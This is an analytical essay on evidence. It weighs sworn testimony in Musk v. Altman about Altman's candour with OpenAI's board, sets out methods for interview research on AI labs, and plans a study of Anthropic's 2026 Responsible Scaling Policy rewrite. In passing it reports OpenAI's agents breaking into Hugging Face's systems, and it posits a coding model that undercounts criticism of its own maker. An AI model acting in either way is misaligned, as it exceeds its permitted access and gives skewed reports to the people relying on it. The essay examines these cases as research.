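The four apparent sources in early 2026 were Murati, Sutskever, Toner and Hagey. They count as little more than one, because Sutskever and Toner were repeating Murati, and Hagey may have been too. They would count as more if the screenshots include Kwon's reply or if Kwon spoke to Hagey himself.

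Musk's lawyer made a similar count when he cross-examined Altman, citing eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to people. Their comments could be good evidence of a habit if each described a different incident from personal knowledge, as some of the directors could. In Hagey's account, as thezvi summarises it, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley had said no such thing. Sutskever knows what Altman told him and McCauley knows what she said, so neither depends on Murati. If both are right, Altman is more likely to have misreported Kwon's views too. This evidence is indirect, because someone who misquotes one colleague may quote another correctly.

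### GPT-4 in India

Hagey's reporting also included an accusation, according to thezvi, that Altman let Microsoft launch a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and did not tell the directors. Even if the launch came before the review, Altman may not have allowed it, since Microsoft's staff might have gone ahead without asking him.

According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft released the model in India before the deployment safety board had reviewed it. She also said that this model did not pose a huge risk. That concession makes her more believable, since a witness who only wanted to damage OpenAI would be unlikely to volunteer it. Her testimony supports the order of events, but it is much weaker evidence of what Altman knew, unless she saw him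 approve the launch or read a message in which he did.

The Mendocino Voice reported that OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which studied the risks of advanced AI, and that she left at the end of 2024 because she saw no other post there that would let her continue the work. That may have coloured her view of the company, which she described as increasingly focused on products, but it is a poor explanation for a claim about dates that OpenAI could check in its own files.

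The order of events would be clear from dated records of when users in India first had access to the model and when the safety board approved it. Microsoft may have copies of both records, since *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's excerpt, describes a safety committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. Microsoft was a defendant, and its lawyers in court usually had witnesses confirm that the company had not been there, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

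Hagey reported a related claim that should be even easier to check. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Several directors could have heard Altman's statement, and minutes may record it. The committee's approval records would show whether he was right, but not whether he had knowingly inflated the number or had counted two requests that were still pending.

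In her deposition, McCauley described the distrust that such episodes caused. She said that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and blamed repeated crises on Altman's behaviour. She is an excellent witness to the directors' state of mind. But Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, so McCauley's distrust came partly from what they said and can't independently confirm it. Some of her evidence about the days after the firing was also second-hand. She and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup", but the employees who took the calls could confirm this much better than she could.

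### ChatGPT and the directors

The accusation that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board has better sources, because directors know first-hand whether anyone told them. Toner and Shivon Zilis, both directors at the time, did not have to rely on Murati or Sutskever for it. Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication".

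Neither Toner nor Zilis was neutral. Toner had voted to fire Altman. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. But she also sent Altman a warm message after his firing, so she was not simply his enemy. Both women were critical of how Altman had treated the board, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents would be. Still, each was describing what she herself did or did not receive.

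Zilis's answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition, and she recalled messages that she had earlier said she didn't remember. She explained that she had since reviewed documents numerous times, to which Eddy replied, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." When she was shown a text she had sent Musk about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, she accepted that it existed but said it was "not in my neurons". The deposition is valuable because it records what she could recall before most of that review.

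Her statement about the "entire board" can't be strictly true, because Altman was a director. It is also a claim about other people's reactions. Toner said she wasn't surprised that she hadn't been told, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Toner could have been both unsurprised and extremely concerned, but the two accounts suggest different moods. Emails between the directors in the following weeks would show whether they protested at the time or came to see the launch as a scandal only after ChatGPT became popular.

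Toner and Zilis can each establish that she had no warning of ChatGPT's launch. It is harder to establish that no outside director had any, since a single email sent to one of the others before the launch would disprove it. Altman's reason for not telling Toner and Zilis is harder still to establish. Toner concluded that he was not motivated to help the board oversee the company, but he may have thought the launch too minor to mention, since nobody yet knew how many people would use ChatGPT. An interviewer could test these explanations by asking which earlier launches OpenAI had announced to the board and whether any rule required notice.

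### Evidence in Altman's favour

Some of Altman's colleagues defended him under oath. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that in his "direct experiences" with Altman he felt Altman had been honest with him. Achiam was careful to speak only about what he had seen himself. His testimony counts against the idea that Altman misleads everyone he works with, but it does little to answer Murati's complaint that Altman told different people different things, because someone who heard only one version might have no reason to doubt it. Achiam also still worked for a company that Altman ran, so he risked nothing by praising him.

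Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been forthright about his financial conflicts of interest and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy. Such a note can be checked against Altman's investments, which makes it better evidence than general praise. However, Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return in late 2023, so he has no first-hand knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo conversation, the test in India or the launch of ChatGPT. Altman may also have become more careful after losing his job over a lack of candour.

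OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the great majority of staff had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. More than 750 people signed, which is strong evidence that they wanted him back, or at least feared what would happen to the company without him, but weak evidence that he had been honest with the board. Most of them had never seen Sutskever's memo, and Murati and Sutskever, who had done most to accuse Altman, signed the letter too.

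Sutskever testified that the board rushed the firing and that its directors were inexperienced in board matters. The rush matters for the accusations too, because a more patient board might have asked Kwon what he had told Altman. A short conversation in November 2023 could have answered a question that was still unresolved in a lawsuit two and a half years later.

### What the verdict left open

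The jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's suit, according to The Standard. It found that he had waited too long to file, so the verdict doesn't settle any of the claims about the safety board, India or ChatGPT. Nor does it show that the jurors believed Altman, although Molo had told them that OpenAI could not win if they didn't. Once they decided that Musk was late, they had to find for OpenAI even if they believed every witness against Altman.

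The evidence supports some parts of each accusation much better than others.

| Claim | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Murati criticised Altman's management while she worked for him | Documented | Her memo of September 2022 |
| Sutskever told directors that Altman had lied to Murati about the safety review | Documented | His memo, an exhibit at his deposition |
| Altman told Murati that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the review | Sworn but disputed | Murati's testimony; Altman maintains that he is honest |
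| Microsoft launched GPT-4 in India before the review | Sworn but disputed | Campbell's testimony; OpenAI contests the wider case about its conduct |
| Toner and Zilis had no notice of ChatGPT | Sworn but disputed | Their own testimony; the dispute is mainly about what it shows about Altman |
| Altman knew that what he told Murati was false | Unresolved | Depends on what Kwon had told him |
| Altman personally allowed the launch in India | Unresolved | Depends on who at OpenAI and Microsoft approved it |
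| Altman deliberately kept the board in the dark about ChatGPT | Unresolved | Depends on his reasons and on normal practice at the time |

"Documented" here means that a record shows someone made an accusation, not that the accusation was true. The sworn claims also vary in strength. Toner's statement that she herself did not know about ChatGPT should carry more weight than a colleague's guess about Altman's motives. All the unresolved claims are about what Altman knew or intended.

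### Starting from records instead

Hagey, Farrow and Marantz started with interviews and checked them against documents, but an inquiry can also start with the documents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, two outside groups, METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examined internal material from OpenAI. Investigators who have logs made during an incident don't need to ask staff to remember the order of events.

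Such material is more useful when investigators can run their own searches, question staff without a manager present and publish without the company's approval. If the company picks the files, investigators face the same problem as the directors who read Sutskever's screenshots, since everything may be authentic and the most important message may still be missing. Freedom to publish is a practical concern because OpenAI made redactions to what METR could share from a later pilot project. The October dismissals, which included METR's main technical contact, have made the freedom of staff to talk to investigators a concern too.

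A system's logs can show that a safeguard failed at a certain hour, but to learn why someone had judged the safeguard good enough, investigators would need the approval, the messages around it and probably an interview with whoever signed it. Similarly, for GPT-4 Turbo, the safety board's files could show within minutes whether and when the board reviewed the model, and Kwon's messages might show what advice he gave. If he gave it in an unrecorded conversation, the only evidence would be what he and Altman remember.

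## Qualitative and quantitative standards for interview evidence

Lawyers in Musk v. Altman could make Sutskever explain under oath how he knew what Altman had told Murati, but academic researchers can't compel anyone to answer. Researchers also disagree about what makes an interview good evidence. A statistician may ask for a margin of error, which an ethnographer may think misses the point of talking to people. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1990s, and their arguments matter for research on labs because people use staff interviews to support very different kinds of claim.

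### One logic for all research

King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Designing Social Inquiry*, argue that statistical and qualitative research differ in style but share one logic of inference. A researcher with 2,000 survey forms and a researcher with eight interviews both use what they observed to learn about what they did not. Both should make their methods public, so that others can find their mistakes, and report how uncertain their conclusions are. King and colleagues think these rules help most when evidence is scarce, because clear and plentiful evidence may lead to a roughly correct answer even when the reasoning is flawed.

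King and colleagues consider the failure to report uncertainty perhaps the most serious problem with qualitative research in political science. As one remedy, Neustadt and May suggested asking policymakers how much of their own money they would bet on a conclusion. King and colleagues add that one must also ask at what odds. A researcher who writes that a lab overruled its safety team would then have to decide whether she would bet on that claim at even odds or only at much better ones.

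They also warn against revising a theory to fit contrary evidence without testing the revision. Suppose a researcher concludes from interviews that labs shorten safety tests whenever a rival is about to launch, then finds a lab that kept to its schedule under the same pressure. If she adds "except at labs with a strong safety team", she needs to test the new version on new cases before treating it as confirmed.

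None of this means replacing conversations with questionnaires. King and colleagues think that an interviewer who has studied someone's background is less likely than a survey researcher to misjudge that person's politics, but more likely to generalise too far from the few people she met.

### Evidence that is not another row

Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006) reply in *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology* that some of the best evidence does not fit the format statisticians use, which is usually a table with a row for each case and a column for each variable. They call a whole row a "data-set observation". In a study of 40 model launches, one row might give the lab, the number of days of testing and whether a rival launched that month. A "causal-process observation" is a piece of information about context, process or mechanism that helps explain an outcome but is not part of such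 a table. An example is an email in which an executive refuses to give the testers another week.

One of their examples is Ignaz Semmelweis's work at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s, where women in one maternity clinic died more than two and a half times as often as women in another. Semmelweis knew that the deadlier clinic trained doctors and the other trained midwives, but not why this mattered. Then a student's knife pricked his colleague Jakob Kolletschka during an autopsy, and Kolletschka died of what seemed to be the same disease as the mothers. Medical students, unlike midwives, went from autopsies to examining patients. In May 1847 Semmelweis ordered doctors and students to disinfect their hands, and the death rate in their clinic fell to the level of the other. Kolletschka's death alone had suggested the explanation, and Semmelweis could then check it against the death rates.

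Beck (2005), in *Is causal-process observation an oxymoron?*, doubts that anyone can observe a causal process. He discusses Susan Stokes's research on why Latin American presidents adopted free-market policies. Stokes compared 38 cases and looked more closely at three presidents, including Alberto Fujimori of Peru. After his election, Fujimori met leaders who convinced him of the case for such policies. Beck accepts that a researcher can find out whom Fujimori met and how those present explained his choice. But he asks why anyone should take their explanations at face value, since policymakers often claim they chose a policy because it was a good one.

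Brady and colleagues answered that nobody observes causation directly in a statistical table either. They said researchers infer it from both qualitative and quantitative evidence, and anyone who dislikes the word "observation" can call causal-process observations "causal-process information" instead. Beck still maintained in *Causal Process "Observation"* (Beck 2010) that qualitative information cannot be meaningfully added to a quantitative data set.

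Part of Beck's objection is that social scientists should look for general laws. This matters less for lab decisions, because he concedes that careful process tracing is relevant to why Fujimori chose his policies, and why OpenAI launched a model in a particular week is the same kind of question. His doubt about participants' explanations still applies in full. If an executive says she kept a launch date for the sake of customers, calling her statement a causal-process observation does not make it more reliable.

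### Interviews as evidence of how people see events

Interpretive researchers study how people make sense of their actions and circumstances. They treat an interview as shaped by both people, so the interviewer's identity is part of the evidence. A lab employee may describe the same launch differently to a former colleague, a reporter and a professor known for warning about AI. Many of these researchers doubt that correcting for such differences would leave a single objective account.

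This approach can make even false statements useful. The political scientist Lee Ann Fujii, who interviewed Rwandans about the 1994 genocide, argued in *Shades of Truth and Lies* (2010) that rumours, inventions, denials, evasions and silences are valuable data. If several employees of a lab wrongly believe that managers read all their messages, the rumour is still good evidence of how safe staff feel about objecting.

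Understanding how people saw events can also correct an explanation of what they did. Vaughan could explain the Challenger launch only after she understood what a "waiver" meant to people at NASA. At a lab, "safety signed off" might mean that the safety team judged a model safe, or only that it had finished its checks. An interviewer who doesn't ask which meaning was intended could misreport a true statement.

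King and colleagues come close to the interpretive view when they discuss an informant who claims not to know something. They point out that the researcher has a valid record only of what the informant said, and that in a repressive country, claiming ignorance might be a political statement. They advise researchers to stick to what they can measure, whereas an interpretive researcher might want to study what the informant meant.

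### Which standard suits which claim

The best standard depends on the claim. The table pairs common standards with invented claims about a lab.

| Standard | What it checks | A claim it suits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Whether chance decided whom the researcher approached | A third of safety staff distrust the release process | Why the lab released a particular model |
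| Margin of error | How far chance could move a random sample's result | Between 25 and 41 percent of them distrust it | How people who replied differ from those who didn't |
| Saturation | Whether more interviews still bring new themes | Staff raise nine kinds of concern | Whether the concerns are justified |
| Agreement between coders | Whether two people label the same passages alike | Twelve interviewees complained about deadlines | Whether the deadlines were too short |
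| Triangulation | Whether different kinds of evidence agree | The testers had seven days | Why they had only seven |
| Replication | Whether another team gets the same result | Staff rarely use the internal hotline | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Trustworthiness criteria | Whether the findings reflect what participants meant | Testers saw the final review as a formality | Whether it was a formality |

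Triangulation works best when the kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Brady and colleagues describe how John Snow investigated cholera in London in the 1840s and 1850s. He traced individual infections, including a man who died after renting a room where a sailor had had the disease. He also compared death rates in areas served by two water companies, one of which drew from a sewage-filled stretch of the Thames. A few case histories could have been coincidences, and the areas could have differed in other ways, but neither problem explains why both kinds of evidence pointed to contaminated water. At a lab, a tester's memory and a testing log can similarly support each other.

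Replication can mean reanalysing the same transcripts, which checks the original researcher's interpretation, or holding new interviews. New interviews suit lasting features of a workplace, such as how staff raise concerns, but they are a poor way to check an account of a past launch, because participants will have forgotten more and may have read the first study. King and colleagues also expect researchers with privileged access to try to secure similar access for others. If a lab gives only one researcher access, nobody else can check the findings.

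Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba thought the usual scientific standards did not suit interpretive work, so they proposed four others in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). Credibility means that the findings fit participants' own experience. Transferability means that the researcher gives enough detail for readers to judge whether the findings apply elsewhere. Dependability requires a consistent and documented process, and confirmability requires that the findings come from the data and not from the researcher's wishes.

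Lincoln and Guba recommended member checking, which means showing findings to participants. It is a good test of whether a tester felt ignored, since she can correct the researcher, but a poor test of whether an executive ignored her, because the executive may reject a true finding and the tester may approve a false one. They also recommended an audit trail that lets an outsider follow the researcher's notes from interview to conclusion, which is useful for testing both claims.

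### What saturation can show

Many researchers justify a small sample by saying they reached saturation. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, noticed that articles recommending saturation rarely explained how to recognise it. They tested the idea on 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria. The interviews were about how women talk about sex and how accurately they report their sexual behaviour to researchers.

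Guest and colleagues coded the transcripts six at a time and recorded each change to their list of codes. They defined saturation as the point at which new data produced little or no change to the list. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes. The first six interviews yielded 80 of them (73 percent), and the first twelve yielded 100 (92 percent). The 30 Nigerian interviews added only five codes, and just one of these was new in substance.

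Later research has produced broadly similar results. In *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi found that nine of their 25 interviews were enough to identify the range of issues, but that fully understanding those issues took 16 to 24. Hennink and Kaiser (2022) reviewed 23 articles that had tested saturation, 17 with real data and six with statistical models. The studies with real data typically reached saturation within 9 to 17 interviews, and most had narrow aims and participants who were fairly similar to one another.

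Guest and colleagues chose women who met the same criteria and asked them the same main questions in the same order, conditions that may not hold at a lab. Two of the codes they added in Nigeria were for sex workers on a college campus, who typically didn't describe themselves as sex workers. A researcher who interviews twelve product engineers about a launch might likewise stop hearing new themes, then hear several from the first safety tester she interviews.

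In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object to using saturation to decide when to stop collecting data in the interpretive style of analysis they practise. They argue that researchers create meaning by interpreting data rather than finding it already there, so there is no fixed set of themes to exhaust. When to stop is then a judgement that researchers cannot fully make in advance.

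Even genuine saturation does not make a claim true. Suppose everyone in a department has heard a rumour that the lab forged a test result. Twelve employees repeat it, no new themes appear, and the researcher stops, though she effectively has only one source. The thirteenth person might be the one who ran the test and can explain the odd result. For a claim about a particular event, a researcher should continue until she has approached everyone likely to know about it, even if the last five people told her nothing new.

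### Coders and counts

Researchers often report how far two coders agreed using a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and mark those that complain about rushed testing. Each marks ten, but only five are the same. They agree on those five and on the 85 that neither marked, or 90 percent of the passages. If each had marked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Guest and colleagues discussed and resolved any code with a kappa of 0.5 or less, and their overall kappa was 0.82.

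King and colleagues recommend making the coding rules more precise when coders disagree, then trying again. This makes the labels consistent, but the coders may all make the same mistake. For example, if the rules count every mention of a deadline as a complaint, two well-trained coders will agree, and both will overcount complaints.

Once researchers have labelled the passages, they can easily count how many participants made a given point. Counting participants is better than counting passages, since one engineer may repeat the same complaint many times. A count such as "17 of 25 participants" is informative if everyone answered the same question and the researcher explains what qualified as a yes. It keeps a writer from presenting one vivid quotation as the general view, and it prompts readers to ask about the other eight.

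McLean's warning about topics that never came up in an interview applies to such counts. Suppose interviewers asked only 19 of the 25 people whether their lab had shortened a test, and 17 said yes and two said no. Reporting this as "17 of 25" would suggest that eight people disagreed or were unsure, when six of them were never asked. A researcher should report 17 yes, two no and six not asked.

Reporting 17 of 25 interviewees as "68 percent of lab researchers" adds false precision. Even if the 25 were a random sample of a large workforce, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 83 percent. If they were volunteers, the interval would also leave out a larger problem, which is that people who chose to talk may differ from those who didn't.

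### When a language model does the coding

Language models can now do much of the work of coding interviews, and Field and colleagues had machine help in coding their 25 interviews with AI researchers. A model can apply the same instructions to hundreds of transcripts without tiring. But it may make the same mistake each time, so running one model twice is not equivalent to using two coders. Researchers should publish the instructions and name the exact version of the model, because the company may later change or withdraw it. They should also check every quotation against the transcript, in case the model has invented or altered it.

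If a model's maker is one of the companies whose staff were interviewed, the model may miss more criticism of its maker than of a rival, perhaps because its training included so much of the company's own account of itself. Suppose human coders find 40 complaints in 100 passages about the model's maker and another 40 in 100 passages about a rival. The model finds 28 of the complaints about its maker and 36 of those about the rival, with no false positives. Its kappa with the human coders is 0.83, slightly better than the score Guest and colleagues reported, yet its results would wrongly suggest that the rival's staff complain more.

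The researcher could discover this by calculating kappa separately for each company, which gives 0.74 for the maker and 0.92 for the rival. She could also swap the company names in some transcripts to see whether the labels change, or compare models from different developers. Human coders should check a random selection of passages, including some where the model found nothing, without seeing its labels.

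Confidentiality may be a bigger worry than bias. A researcher who uploads interviews with a lab's employees to that lab's own model gives their words to the employer she promised to protect them from. The lab may have promised not to store or read the interviews, but an interviewee who fears a leak investigation has good reason to want stronger protection. The researcher can avoid the problem by running a downloadable model on her own computer.

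### How researchers report elite interviews

Readers can apply these standards only if researchers explain what they did, and often they don't. *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* (Özlem Tuncel, 2025) reviewed every article that relied on elite interviews in 13 leading political science journals between 2000 and 2023. It found 145, about 1 percent of the journals' articles. The number of interviews per article ranged from two to 513.

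| Information | Approximate share of articles that gave it |
|---|---|
| Number of people interviewed | 74% |
| Whether the interviews were structured, semi-structured or open | 40% |
| How the researcher recruited people | 29% |
| A list of interviewees, such as their roles | 18% |
| Whether participants gave informed consent | 17% |
| Review by an ethics board | 17% |
| Why the researcher named or anonymised people | 12% |
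| The questions asked | 10% |

Tuncel stresses that poor reporting does not mean the research was poor. Reporting has improved. Nearly all the articles that printed their questions appeared in 2018 or later, and half of those that mentioned an ethics board appeared in 2023. Only three of the 13 journals gave specific guidance on handling qualitative data, so authors had little reason to use scarce space describing how they handled theirs.

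Only 30 percent of the articles had an appendix about the interviews, and those that did were much more likely to list interviewees and explain consent and anonymity. Tuncel concludes that appendices improve reporting. They probably do, since they give authors more space, but authors who write one may also be more careful to begin with.

The idea of a standard appendix comes from Erik Bleich and Robert Pekkanen, who proposed an "interview methods appendix" in 2013. The researcher uses it to explain how she drew up the list of people to approach, who agreed, who refused and whether each category of interviewee reached saturation. A table lists each interview's source, format, length and recording method. The example below covers an invented release decision and adds a column for how each person knew about it.

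| Person | How the researcher found them | Result | Length and record | How they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | Author list of a technical report | Interviewed | 70 minutes, audio | Ran the tests |
| Tester B | Tester A's suggestion | Interviewed | 45 minutes, notes | Heard about the decision from Tester A |
| Product manager | Public profile | Interviewed | 30 minutes, notes | Attended the launch meeting |
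| Head of safety | Author list of a technical report | Declined | – | Attended the launch meeting |
| Executive | Company website | No reply | – | Made the decision |

A reader needs the table to see that just one of the three insiders who described the decision attended the meeting, and that the two people who knew most are missing. But the lab could probably use the table to identify the testers. A researcher could protect them by publishing totals, such as "three of five people, one of whom attended the meeting", and leaving out who recommended whom.

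### Sharing transcripts after promising confidentiality

The sharpest dispute is about whether researchers should publish their transcripts. In 2014 the editors of 27 political science journals committed to requiring authors to make their data available, with exceptions for confidential material. More than a thousand political scientists then signed a petition asking for a delay, partly because the rules for interviews and fieldwork were unclear.

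Supporters of sharing transcripts argue that a reader who sees only selected quotations can't tell what the researcher left out. A tester may have said "they ignored us" and added a minute later that she meant only for the first two days. Opponents reply that removing names often isn't enough to protect people, especially in a small group whose members know one another's projects and turns of phrase. People who expect their words to become public may also say less, so a transcript that readers can check may contain less useful evidence.

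Researchers rarely share interview transcripts or recordings. Tuncel found two articles whose appendices offered them on request and three that explained why sharing was impossible. A more limited option is to annotate particular claims with a short excerpt and an explanation of how it supports the claim. Researchers can also deposit transcripts in an archive that restricts access, though a court may order the archive to release them, as in the Boston College case.

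In interviews with lab staff, a promise of confidentiality should take priority over readers' wish to check the transcript. Participants took a risk because of that promise, and a journal's policy can't release the researcher from it. The researcher can still ask at the start whether a participant would let her publish an edited excerpt or let one outside scholar read the transcript in private. That scholar could confirm that the quotations are accurate and fairly chosen, which would answer the most serious doubt without making the transcript public.

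### What all three approaches require

King and colleagues, Brady and colleagues, and interpretive researchers would all criticize the sentence "Insiders say the lab ignored its safety team." A reader can't tell who the insiders are, how they knew, or whether "ignored" is their word or the writer's. Despite their different views of statistics, all of them expect a researcher to separate what people said from what she concluded, and to explain how she drew her conclusions from what they said.

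Qualitative and quantitative researchers also expect an interviewer to look for evidence against her own interpretation. King and colleagues would have her test rival hypotheses, Brady and colleagues would have her look for clues that rule out an explanation, and interpretive researchers would have her seek out people who saw the same meeting differently. All would want her to say what remains uncertain, although an interpretive researcher might not express the uncertainty as a probability.

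A better version of the sentence might read: "Three of the five people at the May 3 meeting said in separate interviews that the head of safety asked for another week. One of the three remembered it as a passing remark. The executive who chaired the meeting did not reply, and no minutes were available. The head of safety probably did ask, but the wording of the request and the reason it was refused are uncertain." This is less dramatic than the original, but a reader who doubts it knows to ask the other two people at the meeting.

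## How to test an explanation of Anthropic's 2026 policy change

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it uses to manage catastrophic risks from its models. The new version dropped the pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Both versions are public, and supporters and critics have explained the change, so a researcher could plan an interview study around it.

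### What Anthropic changed

The old policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work can't keep up.

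Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until the change, was more explicit. Anthropic wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed level 3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". It also promised to work out the safeguards needed for higher thresholds before training or deploying any model that reached them.

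A footnote in version 2.2 provided that if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations it writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress:

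- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic's promise to pause used to depend mainly on its own safeguards and now depends on its competitors as well. A researcher should quote version 3.0 itself, because Anthropic had issued four later versions by July 8. Anthropic's list of versions links to marked-up comparisons for several other versions but not for 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

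### What people have said about the reasons

In the new policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement the same day: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a single company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

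Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had a different emphasis in a personal post that day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic full-time, and denied that a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted it. His main reason was that the old policy was badly designed. He saw no way to reach the next level of safeguards in time without a pause that might last years, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the thresholds, but he did not think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

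Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. In reply to similar complaints, Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Another commenter suspected financial motives, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stood to become a billionaire when the company went public, as did Karnofsky through his wife.

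Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* attributes a remark about not "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to a board member. Karnofsky used almost the same image. He describes himself as an adviser to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. A researcher should check whether he is the person Semafor quoted before counting the two remarks as separate sources.

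Most of these statements date from after the decision. Some of the ideas in them are older.

| Date | Statement | Relation to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | METR suggests that labs write exceptions into such policies in case rivals rush ahead | Before |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's footnote about lowering its safeguards | Before |
| Shortly before the change | The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest that no company can slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor | Before |
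| February 24, 2026 | The introduction to version 3.0, the announcement and Karnofsky's post | Explanations given afterwards |
| Around the release | Kaplan's remarks to TIME | Explanation given afterwards |
| After the release | Critics' comments | Explanations given afterwards, including memories of earlier conversations |

The earlier statements show that Anthropic did not invent the argument about rivals to justify version 3.0. But the statements are not independent, because Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea behind these policies in 2023, and Anthropic based its policy on METR's framework. Karnofsky said later that he had started pushing for the change in February 2025, which a dated email could confirm.

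### Four rival explanations

Several of the explanations in the table may be true at once. The researcher needs to find out which of them people acted on before the change.

| Explanation | What people should have said or written beforehand | Who would have seen it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders thought pausing alone was useless while rivals continued | Memos on what rivals would do during a pause; early drafts of the promises that depend on competitors | Amodei, the Responsible Scaling Officer, Karnofsky, directors | Leaders rejected a firm promise to pause if rivals did too |
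| Commercial pressure | Estimates of the revenue, customers or investment that a pause would cost; requests from investors or sales staff | Finance and sales leaders, Amodei, directors | Finance leaders had no part in the discussion, and leaders accepted equally costly safety measures |
| Staff could not measure the thresholds well enough to apply them | Inconclusive test reports; complaints from testers that they could not tell whether a model had crossed a line | Testers, the Responsible Scaling Officer | Test results were clear, or the decision came before the difficulties |
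| The political climate had changed | Briefings that regulation had become unlikely; drafts that stop relying on government action | Policy staff, Amodei, directors | Those who decided had never expected regulation, or the decision came before the briefings |

Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This fits two of these explanations, because a pause in that situation might fail to make the world safer and might also lose Anthropic customers. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by asking what else the leaders turned down. If they rejected an expensive measure that would have reduced risk whatever rivals did, the belief that acting alone is useless can't explain that choice.

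That belief also doesn't explain the timing. The footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them, so it could have kept the pledge until that happened. Karnofsky answers that staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans, and that a last-minute change would have taught other labs to scrap such promises when keeping them became inconvenient. An interviewer should find out whether anyone made this argument before the decision.

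The measurement explanation is hard to fit to the dates. Anthropic's main example is biology, where its models pass most quick tests but a long laboratory trial left the danger unclear. Anthropic activated level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the policy change since February. Difficulty with the biology tests could have persuaded his colleagues later, but it could have prompted his proposal only if testers were already struggling by then.

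Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold in doubtful cases. Unclear test results were therefore not a reason by themselves to drop the pledge. They became a serious problem for Anthropic when treating the model as over the threshold might have meant stopping development.

No public document shows that money drove the change. Karnofsky comes closest to an admission when he writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company". This is good evidence that staff understood how much a pause could hurt the company, but weaker evidence that the expected damage decided the matter, because he also thought a pause would do the public little good. The remark also supports his argument that the pledge was distorting Anthropic's judgement, so it is not entirely against his interest.

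Karnofsky and the company seem to disagree about politics, but both could be right. He may have lost hope of strong regulation long before the directors did. The researcher would need to ask Karnofsky and the directors when they last expected such regulation.

A fifth possible explanation is that Anthropic weakened its promises before states could enforce them. As a commenter on Karnofsky's post noted, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that it deals with such requirements in separate documents, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

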